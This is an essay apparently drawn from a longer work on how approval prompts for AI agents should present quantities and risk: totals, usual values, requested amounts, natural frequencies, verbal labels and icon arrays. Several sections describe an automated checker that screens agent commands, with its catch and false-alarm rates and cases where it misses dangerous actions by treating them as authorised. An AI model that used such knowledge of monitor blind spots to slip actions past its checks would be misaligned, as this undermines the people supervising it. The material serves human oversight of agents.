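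An approval prompt nearly always involves separate evaluation. The user with the duplicate contacts may approve because of the reassuring label even though the count matters more, much as the shoppers paid for a clean cover. Printing the count in larger type would make the user more likely to see it but wouldn't help them tell whether it was too high.

One remedy is to turn the prompt into a joint evaluation, and the last of Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues' experiments suggests that this can help. They asked 165 students to imagine running a charitable foundation and state how many lives a treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. The students considered treatments for diseases that killed 15,000, 160,000 or 290,000 people a year, each on its own page. About 65% demanded more lives for the deadlier diseases. Among those students, the median demand rose from 9,000 lives to 60,000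 and then 100,000. All the students then saw the three treatments together, along with the number of lives each would save, and ranked them. Only about 16% ranked them by the proportion of victims saved. The most common ranking put the treatment that saved the most lives first.

That task both gave the number of lives saved and showed the treatments together, so it is hard to say which helped more. A prompt could do both. For example, the agent could show its proposal to delete 4,120 entries that share any detail next to an alternative that deletes only the 38 entries that are exact copies of another entry. The user could see at once that the proposal deletes about a hundred times as many entries. The drawback is that the agent has to come up with a sensible alternative, and if it misunderstood the request, it may get both options wrong.

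Joint evaluation, in which people compare outcomes side by side, can also lead them to overestimate how much a quantity will matter. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two earlier experiments on this with 824 people. In one, some people compared different sales figures for a book, while others considered only one figure. Those who compared figures expected a bigger difference in happiness between selling 80 and 160 copies than the other group's answers showed. They didn't overestimate the difference between selling none and selling 80. The other experiment, about copying positive or negative words, didn't consistently show the effect, so the support is mixed.

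A design team that compares two mock-ups of a preview, one with 41 deletions and one with 4,120, will easily notice the difference and may conclude that no user could miss it, even though each real user will see only one version. A fair test would show each mock-up to a separate group and compare how often the groups approve, much as the birds survey did.

### The share of the total

The simplest comparison figure is the total, as in "4,120 of 4,300 contacts", or 96%. Its main advantage is that it gives a percentage, which everyone knows runs from 0 to 100. In an example from Dickert and colleagues, an aid programme that saves 80% of the people at risk is clearly good, while one that saves 80 people is hard to judge without knowing how many were in danger.

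The same advantage can mislead people. Dickert and colleagues cite research in which people preferred to help a larger proportion of victims even when this meant helping fewer people, and pointing out the trade-off didn't seem to change their minds. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues treat this preference as an error because they hold that a life saved in a large camp is worth as much as a life saved in a small one.

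For an agent's action, though, the proportion can be real evidence. A user looking at the contacts prompt has to judge both how likely the agent is to have made a mistake and how much harm a mistake would do. The share helps with the first judgement, because few address books consist almost entirely of duplicates. The amount of harm depends more on the count, and on which entries are involved. A share is therefore worth showing, but it can be badly misleading when the total is very large or very small, as in these invented cases:

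| Proposed deletion | Total | Share | What the share alone would hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,120 contacts | 4,300 in a personal address book | 96% | Whether the entries really are duplicates |
| 4,120 contacts | 2,000,000 in a company's customer database | 0.2% | Thousands of customers may disappear |
| 2 contacts | 3 on a new phone | 67% | The user could retype both in a minute |
| 40,000 records | 40,000,000 in a national patient register | 0.1% | 40,000 patients may lose their medical history |

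A warning triggered whenever an action affects more than half of the total would appear for the user with the new phone but not for the patient register. A warning based only on the count would do better in these two cases, but it would also appear during every routine clean-up of a large system. It makes sense to show the count and the total together, and to use both if the software has to decide when to warn.

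The choice of total also matters. The user's account might hold 61,000 items, including emails and calendar entries, and 4,120 is only about 7% of that. Or the software might report that it will delete "4,120 of 4,120 matches", which is true but doesn't show the size of the address book. The most useful total is one the user would recognise, in the same unit as the count.

It may help even more to show what would be left. The user could work out "This will leave 180 contacts" by subtraction, but most people have some idea of whether they know more than 180 people, while fewer have an idea of how many duplicates an address book should contain. This advantage is a guess based on the research on evaluability.

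### The usual value

When no total is available, or the total is too large to be informative, the preview can show what is normal. Medicine has long done this with test results. A patient usually can't tell from a cholesterol number whether it is high, so laboratories often print the range of normal values for that test, called a reference range, beside it.

van der Mee, Schaper and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Laboratory Test Results*, reviewed 18 studies of how to display such results, with 12,225 participants in total. The common formats were a number with a reference range and a horizontal bar divided into coloured blocks, with the patient's result marked on it. Participants generally found the bars the most satisfactory and the easiest to use. Adding a reference range, or a goal range chosen for the particular patient, improved their understanding further.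 People who saw bars were also less inclined to look for more information or contact their doctor than people who saw numbers with reference ranges.

The studies mostly measured what people understood, liked and intended. Sixteen used made-up results, only one measured what people actually did, and the quality ranged from poor to excellent. The drop in calls to the doctor is also ambiguous. It spares the patient worry and the doctor time if the results were harmless, but it would be bad if patients with serious results felt reassured too. The same question arises for a user who sees a coloured bar and decides not to open the list of contacts. A preview that reduced checking of harmful and harmless actions alike would make users less cautious without helping them tell the two apart.

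For the address book, the prompt might read "Deletes 4,120 contacts. Past clean-ups deleted 5 to 60." This deletion is almost 70 times the size of the largest previous one, which is a strong reason to look at the list. On a coloured bar, the marker would sit far outside the normal block, and the user would hardly need to read the number. But a linear scale that reached 4,120 would squeeze the normal range into about the first 1.5% of the bar, so the designer would have to cut the bar short or use a compressed scale. Either choice would make the deletion look closer to normal than it is.

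Usual values have other weaknesses. A new user has no past clean-ups, and figures from other people's address books may not apply. An unusual action can be what the user wants, as with the user from the first section whose address book contained 24 copies of everyone. A harmful action can also be of normal size, such as deleting 30 contacts who are the user's entire family. Blood tests have a partly similar problem, because a value slightly outside the usual range isn't necessarily dangerous. One trial in the review tested a display with an additional reference point for harm. An agent's preview could likewise mark the size above which an organisation requires a second person to approve, to help users distinguish serious actions from merely unusual ones.

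If the normal range is based on the agent's own history, and the agent has been deleting slightly too much for months, similar deletions will fall within that range. Basing the range only on actions the user later confirmed as correct would avoid this, but few users are likely to go back and confirm them.

### The amount requested

Like the goal ranges in the medical studies, a preview could also compare the number with what the user wanted. Suppose the user had written, "I think there are about 50 duplicates, please remove them." The prompt could then read, "You expected about 50. This will delete 4,120." The user could see that something is wrong without knowing anything about address books.

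A figure from the user's own request, such as a spending limit, is probably the most informative comparison figure when it is available, because whether an action is safe depends largely on what the user asked for. The total and the usual value are only indirect evidence of what the user asked for. A limit works especially well for money. "Hotel: $340. Your limit: $300" gives the user a clear basis for a decision, while $340 alone could be cheap or expensive depending on the city.

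The figure has to come from the user's own words, however. If the agent restates the task as "remove all duplicates, approximately 4,000" and the software compares the deletion with this restatement, the numbers will match and the mistake will look like a success. A cautious design would quote the user's request, or show no requested amount if the user never gave one.

Most requests contain no number. The software could ask, "About how many duplicates do you expect?" before the agent starts, but people would soon tire of such questions, so it would make sense to ask only before actions that are hard to undo. The answers would also often be poor. Someone whose faulty phone had copied every contact 24 times might guess 50 and then be alarmed by a correct count of 4,120. The mismatch is still useful if it leads the user to check the list and discover the fault, but checking takes time, and a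 hurried user may refuse a good clean-up.

A number that matches the request is also weak evidence that the action is correct, because an agent asked to delete about 50 contacts may have picked the wrong 50.

### Smaller units and familiar comparisons

Some agents work with quantities so large that a total doesn't help people much. An engineer may know that a company's logs contain hundreds of billions of rows without having a feel for the difference between 3 billion and 300 billion. Designers can convert such a number into a smaller one or compare it with something familiar, as when a journalist describes 695,000 square kilometres as about the size of Texas.

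*Large numbers cause magnitude neglect* (Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues, 2022) tested the conversion in four experiments on government spending, each with about 400 people. In one, people rated from 0 to 100 how effective a Covid relief measure would be. Some read about a national package of either $100 billion or $2 trillion, and others about a payment to individuals of either $1,200 or $24,000. The larger amount, 20 times the smaller in both cases, raised the rating by about 36 points for the individual payments but by only about 10 for the national packages.

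The curve v(n) = n^0.3 can't explain this. It implies that a twentyfold increase multiplies the reaction by about 2.5, whether the amounts are in thousands or trillions. People's sensitivity to very large numbers seems to fall even faster than the curve predicts. The comparison is imperfect, because most people know from experience what they could do with $24,000, while nobody has experience of spending $2 trillion.

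Two further experiments dealt with this by testing memory. People read the costs of eight government programmes under time pressure, then ranked the programmes from memory and were paid for accuracy. Guessing would put about 14 of the 28 possible pairs in the right order. In one experiment, people who saw national costs got 17.9 pairs right, and people who saw costs per head got 19.2. The other experiment used a deliberately unfamiliar unit, the "capitol dome", worth $20 million, the estimated cost of the materials in the dome of the US Capitol. A $1 billion programme cost 50 domes. People who saw costs in domes got 19.9 pairs right, against 18.3 for people who saw dollars, so smaller numbers seem to help even when the unit is unfamiliar.

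The improvement also carried over to choices. When people had to fund one of two programmes, they picked the cheaper one 69% of the time if they saw costs per head and 63% if they saw national costs. The gain was modest, and people still made many mistakes with the smaller numbers.

This remedy would help little with the address book, because the experiments compared figures in the millions and billions with figures in the thousands or lower, and 4,120 is already in the lower range. Converting it into another unit would only add a step. The remedy could help with the engineer's logs. If the company has 100 million customers, deleting 3 billion rows means deleting 30 per customer, and deleting 300 billion means deleting 3,000 per customer.

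A smaller number may also make a large action look trivial. A government programme that costs $3 billion works out at about $10 for each person in the United States, which sounds like very little. This isn't a problem when people compare several programmes in the same unit, as they did in most of these experiments, but it could be a serious one in an approval prompt, which usually shows a single action. "Deletes 30 rows per customer" might seem routine to a hurried engineer, even though those rows could be every record of what each customer bought. If the preview uses a smaller unit, it should also show the original number and a usual value in the same unit, such as "normally fewer than 2 per customer".

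Each of these remedies adds figures to the prompt, which divides the user's attention. van der Mee and colleagues note that people with low numeracy already struggle to identify results outside the reference range, and that the difficulty grows with the number of results on the page. A prompt for the contacts could reasonably say, "Delete 4,120 of 4,300 contacts, leaving 180. You expected about 50." Adding the percentage and the range of past clean-ups would bring it to seven numbers, and the user may well read none of them. If there is room for only one comparison, the best choice is probably the amount the user requested. If the user didn't give an amount, the total is a good substitute unless it is tiny or enormous.

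## Percentages, frequencies and words for the chance of harm

A count of 4,120 deletions doesn't show how likely the deletion is to be a mistake. Agent Polis's risk levels and Harness's risk score are attempts to indicate that likelihood. A preview could also print a probability, such as "18% chance that this command is dangerous". People often misjudge such probabilities when they have to work them out, and the same probability can seem larger or smaller depending on how it is worded.

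### What a warning flag is worth

Suppose agents propose 10,000 commands, of which 10 are dangerous. An automated checker catches 89% of the dangerous commands and wrongly flags 0.4% of the harmless ones. If it flags a command, how likely is that command to be dangerous?

About 18% of the commands the checker flags are dangerous, even though it catches 89% of dangerous commands. It flags about 9 of the 10 dangerous commands and about 40, or 0.4%, of the 9,990 harmless ones, so about 9 of its 49 flags are correct. Most flags are false alarms because harmless commands are so much more common.

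Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the false-alarm rate used in this example, which was measured for an early version of the company's automated check on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' work. The 89% comes from a test described in the section on repeated prompts. The base rate of 10 dangerous commands in 10,000 is an assumption, and so is applying both of the checker's rates to the same set of commands. In Anthropic's own test on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, the check caught 83%, but using that figure would lower the answer by only one percentage point.

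The base rate and the false-alarm rate matter much more:

| Dangerous commands per 10,000 | Share caught | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 0.4% | 0.9 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 89% | 0.4% | 8.9 | 40 | 18% |
| 100 | 89% | 0.4% | 89 | 40 | 69% |
| 10 | 93% | 8.5% | 9.3 | 849 | 1% |

The last row uses the rates for the first stage of Anthropic's check, a quick filter that errs on the side of blocking. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the filter flags. It misses a few more dangerous actions but removes about 95% of the false alarms. Without the second stage, a user who investigated every flag would find about one real danger in every 92 flags.

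Even at 18%, a flag is useful because it raises the chance of danger from 1 in 1,000 to about 182 in 1,000. A user who can only approve or refuse should refuse if a dangerous command would do more than about 4.4 times (40 divided by 9) as much harm as a needless refusal. That test is easy to meet if the command might delete a customer database, and harder if it might overwrite a file that the user could regenerate in a minute.

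### Why natural frequencies make the calculation easier

The standard way to calculate the 18% is Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(dangerous | flag) = P(dangerous) × P(flag | dangerous) / [P(dangerous) × P(flag | dangerous) + P(harmless) × P(flag | harmless)]

The vertical bar means "given". With the numbers from the example, this becomes

(0.001 × 0.89) / (0.001 × 0.89 + 0.999 × 0.004) ≈ 0.18

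Few people could do that in their heads. But if we multiply the top and bottom by 10,000, the total number of commands, each product becomes a count. Let a be the number of dangerous commands that the checker flags and b the number of harmless ones. The formula shrinks to

P(dangerous | flag) = a / (a + b) = 9 / (9 + 40)

This argument comes from *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995). Counts like a and b are natural frequencies, which come from following one group of cases and sorting them as they turn up. In the paper's example, a doctor in a society without books has seen 1,000 people, 10 of whom had a certain disease. Eight of those 10 had a particular symptom, and so did 95 of the other 990. To judge how likely a new patient with the symptom is to have the disease, the doctor needs only the 8 and the 95. She needn't remember how common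 the disease is, because those two counts already reflect it.

A company deciding how far to trust its checker can measure how often a flag is right by reviewing the flagged commands afterwards and counting the correct flags and the false alarms. Measuring the base rate or the catch rate is harder because it also requires finding the dangerous commands that the checker missed.

However, the tallies have to come from ordinary use. If a developer tests the same checker on 100 dangerous commands and 100 harmless ones, it will flag 89 of the dangerous commands and, on average, 0.4 of the harmless ones, so more than 99% of its flags will be right. That figure is correct for the test but doesn't help someone whose agents rarely do anything dangerous. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage exclude such samples from their definition because the researcher fixes the size of each group in advance.

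Many people use the term "natural frequencies" more loosely. *Beyond Fracture Probability* (Nguyen, 2026), a review of how doctors explain the risk of broken bones, applies it to statements like "18 out of 100 women like you". Such a statement may be clear, but it already gives the final risk, so the reader has no Bayesian calculation to do. Evidence that natural frequencies help with that calculation therefore doesn't show that "18 out of 100" is better than "18%".

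### How many people get it right

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students in Salzburg 15 problems of this type, on subjects such as breast cancer screening and HIV tests. Each student solved every problem twice, a week apart, in different versions. The versions used either probabilities or natural frequencies. Some gave the base rate, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, while others gave only the two figures needed for the final division. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if the number was right and the student's written work showed a valid method.

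| Information given | Correct with probabilities | Correct with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, catch rate and false-alarm rate | 16% | 46% |
| Only the two figures needed | 28% | 50% |

The most common wrong answer was the share of all cases that had both the disease and a positive test, which would be 9 in 10,000 in the checker example. Another was the catch rate, which is 89% in that example. Physicians make errors this large too. In an older study that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage cite, 95 of 100 physicians put the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram at 70% to 80%, when the correct answer was 7.8%.

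A second experiment compared probabilities for one person ("the probability is 1%") with percentages of a group ("1% of women"). Fifteen students gave 66 correct solutions out of 540 with probabilities and 60 out of 540 with percentages. Mentioning a group didn't help. This fits the theory, because percentages of a group require the same multiplications as probabilities.

Later studies were less encouraging on average. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs that put the success rate at 24% with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. Across the studies, success rates with natural frequencies ranged from about 2% to 90%. McDowell and Jacobs (2016) presented an earlier version of the analysis in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats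 Most Effective?* and reported that the advantage shrank if both versions of a problem came with a visual aid or gave only the figures needed. Even among physicians, only 46% of answers were correct with frequencies in work that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) describe.

These people also had far more time than someone answering an approval prompt. The Salzburg students averaged 73 minutes on their first 15 problems, or about five minutes each. A busy user given the checker's catch rate, its false-alarm rate and the base rate, in any format, probably wouldn't reach a correct estimate.

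The software can calculate the frequency and print "9 of the last 49 flagged commands were dangerous". This spares the user the calculation and, unlike "18%", shows how many cases the figure is based on. With only 49 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 31%.

But if the same sentence appears with every flag, it can't help the user tell one flagged command from another. A more useful figure would vary with the type of command. Suppose that 12 of the 49 flags were for commands that overwrite a project's shared history, and 6 of those 12 were dangerous, while 3 of the other 37 were dangerous. The software could then print "6 of 12" (50%) for commands that overwrite shared history and "3 of 37" (8%) for the rest. The figures become less reliable as the categories get smaller, which limits how finely a designer can divide the commands.

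The user also knows better than the checker what they meant to authorise. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite shared history. A prompt that gives the chance of harm should therefore also show the action, so that the user can judge whether they authorised it.

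### Stating a single chance

After the software calculates the chance of harm, it can show the result as "18%", "18 in 100" or "about 1 in 5". The evidence on which format to use is less consistent than the evidence on Bayesian problems.

A commentary by Ancker and colleagues (2024), *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, describes Making Numbers Meaningful, a set of reviews comparing ways to present health numbers to people without medical training. The reviews treat judging a single probability as a separate task, and they cover effects on feelings, perception, understanding and behaviour. These effects can occur separately, so a format can make a risk feel larger without helping people understand it.

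*Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (2013), a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, accepts either a simple frequency or a simple percentage for a single chance. It puts more weight on naming the group and the period, as in "Every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes". It recommends against "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%", because readers can't tell who the figure applies to. "18% risk" in a prompt has the same fault. It could mean that 18% of similar commands caused harm, that this command will damage 18% of the files, or that a model estimates an 18% chance that its warning is correct.

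*Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* (2020) reports two randomised trials in which neither the number format nor positive or negative framing seemed to affect how well biomedical students and consumers understood summaries of medical research. This suggests that designers would gain little by replacing a percentage with a frequency when readers don't have to calculate anything.

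The wording may still affect how worried people are. In *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* (Kube, Kelley and colleagues, 2026), 244 people read about four fictional medicines with stated side effect chances of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, then estimated their own chance of a side effect. Some participants saw percentages and others saw frequencies such as "1 in 10". Separately, some read the chance that the side effect would occur and others the chance that it wouldn't. For three of the four medicines, people expected more risk when they saw frequencies, and also when they read the chance that the side effect would occur. Neither difference was significant for the rarest side effect, but participants could answer only in whole percentages, which are too coarse to measure a difference at that level.

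This extra worry made the participants' estimates less accurate, because they were already well above the stated figures. The participants had been told that personal risk varies, and some may have had good reason to expect a higher risk than average, but a whole group can't reasonably expect to be far above average. If a preview raised worry equally for every command, it would make users more cautious without helping them tell harmful commands from safe ones.

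Kube and colleagues then tested whether the wording changed what people felt after using a harmless cream that supposedly caused itching. The wording made no significant difference among 179 people. However, few people itched, and in a further experiment, people who had been warned about itching itched no more than people who hadn't. So the research shows fairly clearly that wording affects expectations, but it wasn't a good test of whether wording affects what people later feel.

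Framing matters for previews because the people who write them may want the risk to look smaller or larger. The company that sells an agent could write "82% of flagged commands turn out to be harmless", while a cautious security team could write "18% of flagged commands turn out to be dangerous". Both statements are accurate, but it would be fairer to give both counts: "Of the last 49 flagged commands, 9 were dangerous and 40 were harmless."

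### "1 in X" and changing denominators

Some researchers have found that a chance seems larger when it is written as "1 in X" than in other formats. People may judge 1 in 200 to be a larger chance than 5 in 1,000, though the two are equal.

Dickson, Espa and colleagues (2024), in *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates*, studied how numerical format affects how people perceive change. They told 534 residents of Trento, Italy, that the ratio of immigrants to residents had risen over ten years. About half read that it had risen from 1 per 40 inhabitants to 1 per 15, and the rest read that it had risen from 2.5% to 6.6%. About 77% of the first group called the increase high or very high, compared with 54% of the second.

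Dickson and colleagues suggest that people attend to whichever number changes. The drop from 40 to 15 is a change of 25, while the rise from 2.5 to 6.6 is a change of only about 4. They combined "high" and "very high" because that division gave the largest effect, so the 23-point gap probably overstates the effect. The experiment shows that format changes people's impression of the increase, but it can't show which impression was better, because there is no correct answer to whether the increase was high. Dickson and colleagues also mention an Italian study that found no "1 in X" effect and a review that concluded the effect was weaker than first thought.

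A small experiment suggests that "X in 100" is the safer choice. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From numerical to empathy*, asked 60 health professionals to name a guaranteed sum of money that would be as attractive as a gamble. The researchers inferred from the answers how far each person over- or underestimated the gamble's probability. This error was smaller when the probability was written as "X in 100" than as "1 in X" or a percentage. But the method can't fully separate a misjudged probability from a dislike of gambling, and the experiment also varied whether participants had been promised a gift.

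The negatively framed frequencies in Kube and colleagues' study took the form "1 in X", but that form doesn't explain all the extra worry, because frequencies also raised expected risk when the wording was positive, as in "9 in 10 chance of not occurring". The two studies used different people and tasks, and the advantage of "X in 100" over percentages is not settled.

A better reason to avoid "1 in X" in a series of prompts is that X gets smaller as the risk gets larger. A user who sees "1 in 200" on one command and "1 in 50" on the next has to remember that the smaller number means the greater risk. Writing these as "5 in 1,000" and "20 in 1,000" lets the user compare them at a glance.

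Natural frequencies from a log can also be hard to compare, because their denominators keep changing. A user might see "9 of 49" for one type of command and "30 of 200" for another. Someone who focuses on the 30 and overlooks the 200 may think the second is riskier, although it is 15% and the first is about 18%. Psychologists call this denominator neglect. The software could put each frequency on a common scale and then give the evidence, as in "About 18 in 100 (9 of 49 so far)" and "About 15 in 100 (30 of 200 so far)". This adds a few more numbers, so it seems worthwhile only where users compare risks.

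### Labels such as "high risk"

A verbal label takes up less room than a fraction, and even a hurried user can read it, but people disagree about what labels mean. Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, reviewed ten randomised trials of written health information. They found that people thought side effects were more likely when they read a verbal description than when they read a number, and that the usual descriptions led them to overestimate the risk.

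"High risk" is especially ambiguous because it can refer to the chance of harm, the amount of harm or both. A designer could defend labelling the command with an 18% chance of being dangerous either "low risk" or "high risk". Danger is "unlikely" on the scale used by the UN's climate panel, where the word covers chances of up to 33%. But the command is also about 180 times as likely to be dangerous as the average command in the example, and it might delete a company's records.

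The same confusion has caused alarm in public health. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, recall that when the World Health Organization's cancer agency put processed meat in its top category of carcinogens in 2015, many people thought this showed how much the meat raises the risk, but the category only shows whether something can cause cancer. A preview that marks every deletion as "critical" can lead to the same mistake, because the label describes a type of action and not the chance that a particular deletion is wrong.

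Their own experiment tested how language models choose labels, which matters because agents' previews often rely on a model. It gave nine models sets of simulated probabilities and had them choose from seven phrases, ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Most gave consistent answers to identical questions but matched the phrases to the numbers poorly, and they tended to overstate the likelihood. Only GPT-5.4 matched them well, with an average error of 0.08 from the experts' reference values on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.24 to 0.41 for the other models. Most of the other models were small, and more recent large ones probably do at least as well as GPT-5.4.

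The models did worse when they had to describe how uncertain a prediction was. They mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", whatever the data showed, and even GPT-5.4 scored poorly. Giving them the correct summary figures didn't help, so their difficulty was in turning numbers into words. In a preview, ordinary software can do this instead, using a fixed table to choose the phrase and printing the number beside it, for example "Unlikely to be dangerous (about 18 in 100), but would delete customer records". This keeps the chance of harm separate from the amount, and the number limits how far a reader can misinterpret the word.

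### Who benefits from which format

Researchers usually measure numeracy with a short test. A typical question is how many times a fair coin will land on heads in 1,000 tosses. Dickson and colleagues used five multiple-choice questions, and their participants got an average of 3.2 right. Wang and colleagues used eleven questions, and all 60 health professionals answered every one correctly, so the results can't be extended to people who find numbers difficult. Many studies divide participants at the median score, so someone with "low numeracy" in a group of students might count as highly numerate in the general population.

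In *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, Chapman and Liu (2009) found that natural frequencies mainly helped people with high numeracy in a sample of 342 college students. They conclude that people need a certain level of skill before they can use even natural frequencies. Other studies have found benefits for children, older adults and people with low numeracy, so the evidence is mixed. For single chances, Nguyen reports that adding icon arrays helps even people with very low numeracy.

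Numeracy may also affect how much risk people will accept. In a study that Nguyen describes, women who had osteoporosis or were at risk of a fracture gave the fracture risk at which they would accept medication. The median was 10% among the more numerate and 5% among the less numerate. Neither group was necessarily wrong, since people can reasonably differ over when a medicine is worthwhile. But if users of agents differ in the same way, some would approve an action with an "8% chance of harm" and others would refuse it, even if they all wanted the same thing from the agent. An organisation that wants consistent decisions would have to set the threshold itself and show users whether the action exceeds it.

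Some users will be more confident with numbers than their skills justify, and they seem likely to make the worst use of a checker's statistics. If they read "catches 89% of dangerous commands" as "this command is 89% likely to be dangerous", they have no reason to look for help. A less confident user might open the details or ask a colleague.

The closest recent evidence concerns knowledge of AI rather than numeracy. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 500 people on using chatbots for health information. Among those who saw only a standard disclaimer, people who knew less about AI reported more trust in chatbots and more confidence about when to rely on them. More detailed warnings reduced trust but increased this confidence only among people who already knew more about AI. The knowledge test had only two questions, and the researchers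 measured how confident people felt, not whether they made good decisions.

If people are similarly overconfident with numbers, a more detailed explanation of the checker's error rates would mostly help users who already understand such figures. Showing the calculated result, with its reference group, would help the others more because they would have no calculation to get wrong.

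## Pictures, lists and named examples in place of a bare count

Even when the software does the arithmetic, the user still has to interpret the number. Designers can instead show the number as a picture or show the items it counts. Most of the research is about pictures and comes from medicine, but for an agent's actions, showing the items is probably more useful.

### Part and whole in one picture

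An icon array of 100 squares would show the proposed deletion of contacts like this:

```
■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■
■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■
■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■
■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■
■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■
■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■
■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■
■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■
■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■
■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ □ □ □ □
```

Each square stands for 43 contacts, and the four empty squares are roughly the 180 that would remain. "4,120 of 4,300" gives the same information, but the reader has to compare two four-digit numbers to see that almost all the contacts would be removed.

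A risk can seem less serious when a picture of it includes the people who were not harmed. *Using Icon Arrays to Communicate Medical Risks* (Galesic, Garcia-Retamero and Gigerenzer, 2009) describes earlier research on accidents caused by bad tyres. Pictures of only the drivers who had accidents made people willing to pay more for better tyres. Charts that also included the drivers without accidents had the opposite effect, making the risk seem less serious than numbers did.

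### Effects on understanding

Galesic and her co-authors tested icon arrays on 59 people aged 62 to 77 and 112 university students. The participants read about three medical treatments or tests, including aspirin, which lowers certain patients' risk of a stroke or heart attack from 8% to 7%. Half the participants read both percentages, and the other half read only that aspirin reduces the risk by 13%. Half of each group also saw icon arrays, which were two grids of 1,000 circles, one for patients who took aspirin and one for patients who didn't. Everyone then estimated how many people in 1,000 would fall ill with and without the treatment.

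The grids made people's answers more accurate, most of all among people with low numeracy for their age group. But giving people both percentages improved accuracy considerably more than adding the grids did. A designer with limited time should therefore provide both percentages before adding grids.

Recent trials that compared icon arrays with well-written text have found less benefit from the arrays. van Strien-Knippenberg, Timmermans and colleagues (2024), in *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70*, asked 219 women to imagine they had breast cancer and choose between three options after surgery. The women saw the ten-year survival rates as text, a bar graph or an icon array.

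| | Text | Bar graph | Icon array |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered all three questions about which option was better | 84% | 84% | 82% |
| Gave all four exact figures correctly | 42% | 36% | 30% |
| Chose hormone therapy with chemotherapy | 62% | 56% | 68% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, in understanding or in the choice of treatment. The trial was only large enough to detect moderate effects, so icon arrays may still help or hurt a little. The text was also hard to improve on, because it put each option in its own block and presented probabilities according to established advice.

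A second experiment, with 282 women, added the chances of side effects. Among women who saw these chances as a picture without further explanation, those with low health literacy felt better informed than those with high literacy. But the picture didn't significantly improve anyone's understanding. A similar effect could be a problem in an approval prompt, since a user who feels well informed has less reason to look at the details.

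Bradley, Hunt and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 858 parents, partners and professionals in Britain to see risks around birth in one of seven formats (*How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*). People understood all seven formats well. When asked to pick the larger of two risks, those shown an array of 100 human figures did best, averaging 97.5% correct against 95.8% for the next best format.

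People compared small risks less accurately when they saw an array of only ten figures. About 15% of them failed to identify 4 in 100 as larger than 2 in 100, compared with 2% of those who saw 100 figures. This is probably because ten figures can represent such risks only by colouring part of one figure. People who got none or two of the four numeracy questions right tended to prefer the ten-figure version even though they compared risks less well with it. So asking users which preview they like best is a poor way to choose one. As 86% of the participants had a university education, we can't conclude much from the survey about people who struggle with numbers.

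### Effects on repeated decisions

Someone who supervises an agent accepts or refuses one risk after another. Price, Carlock and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of icon arrays to communicate risk*, tested icon arrays in a game with the same structure. On each of 75 turns, students could try to defuse a bomb or pass. Success earned 10 points, and an explosion cost more. With a 5% chance of an explosion that would cost 90 points, trying was worth

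0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 points

on average. If the explosion would cost 290 points, trying lost 5 points on average. A good player would try when the stake was 90 and pass when it was 290.

In the main comparison, 113 students saw the chance of an explosion as a percentage, as an icon array with the marked icons grouped, or as an icon array with the marked icons scattered. Neither array significantly improved their scores or helped them distinguish good risks from bad ones. But students who saw scattered icons took fewer risks, especially when the chance was high. In a further experiment, people judged the chances directly, and the results suggested that scattered icons make a chance look larger.

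The size of the grid can have a similar effect. In another experiment by Galesic and colleagues, people judged the same risk to be more serious in a grid of 1,000 icons than in a grid of 100. They also judged risks to be less serious when shown as icons than as numbers. A designer could therefore make users more or less worried by changing the grid, even if the chance of harm stayed the same. Keeping the grid size consistent and grouping the marked icons would at least prevent these effects from varying between prompts.

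### Space, large totals and reading time

Many coding agents run in a terminal, a text window that is traditionally 80 characters wide and 24 lines high. A grid with one character for each of the 4,300 contacts would take 54 lines, so the user couldn't see it all at once. A grid of 100 squares would fit, but each square would stand for 43 contacts.

A grid of 100 squares works badly when the action affects a small share of a very large total. If the agent deletes 4,120 of 2,000,000 customers, each square stands for 20,000 customers, and the deletion fills about a fifth of one square. Leaving that square empty would hide the deletion, and filling it would make the deletion look almost five times as large.

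Very large grids can help show that something is rare. Fansher, Walls and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative visualizations*, cite their earlier finding that a picture of one marked dot among a million made people less worried about serious side effects of Covid vaccines. An impact preview often has to show that a loss is serious even though it is a small share of the total. In the national patient register example, a grid of 1,000 icons would show the 40,000 lost records as a single marked icon. An icon array can therefore mislead in the same way as a percentage, by making a large loss look small.

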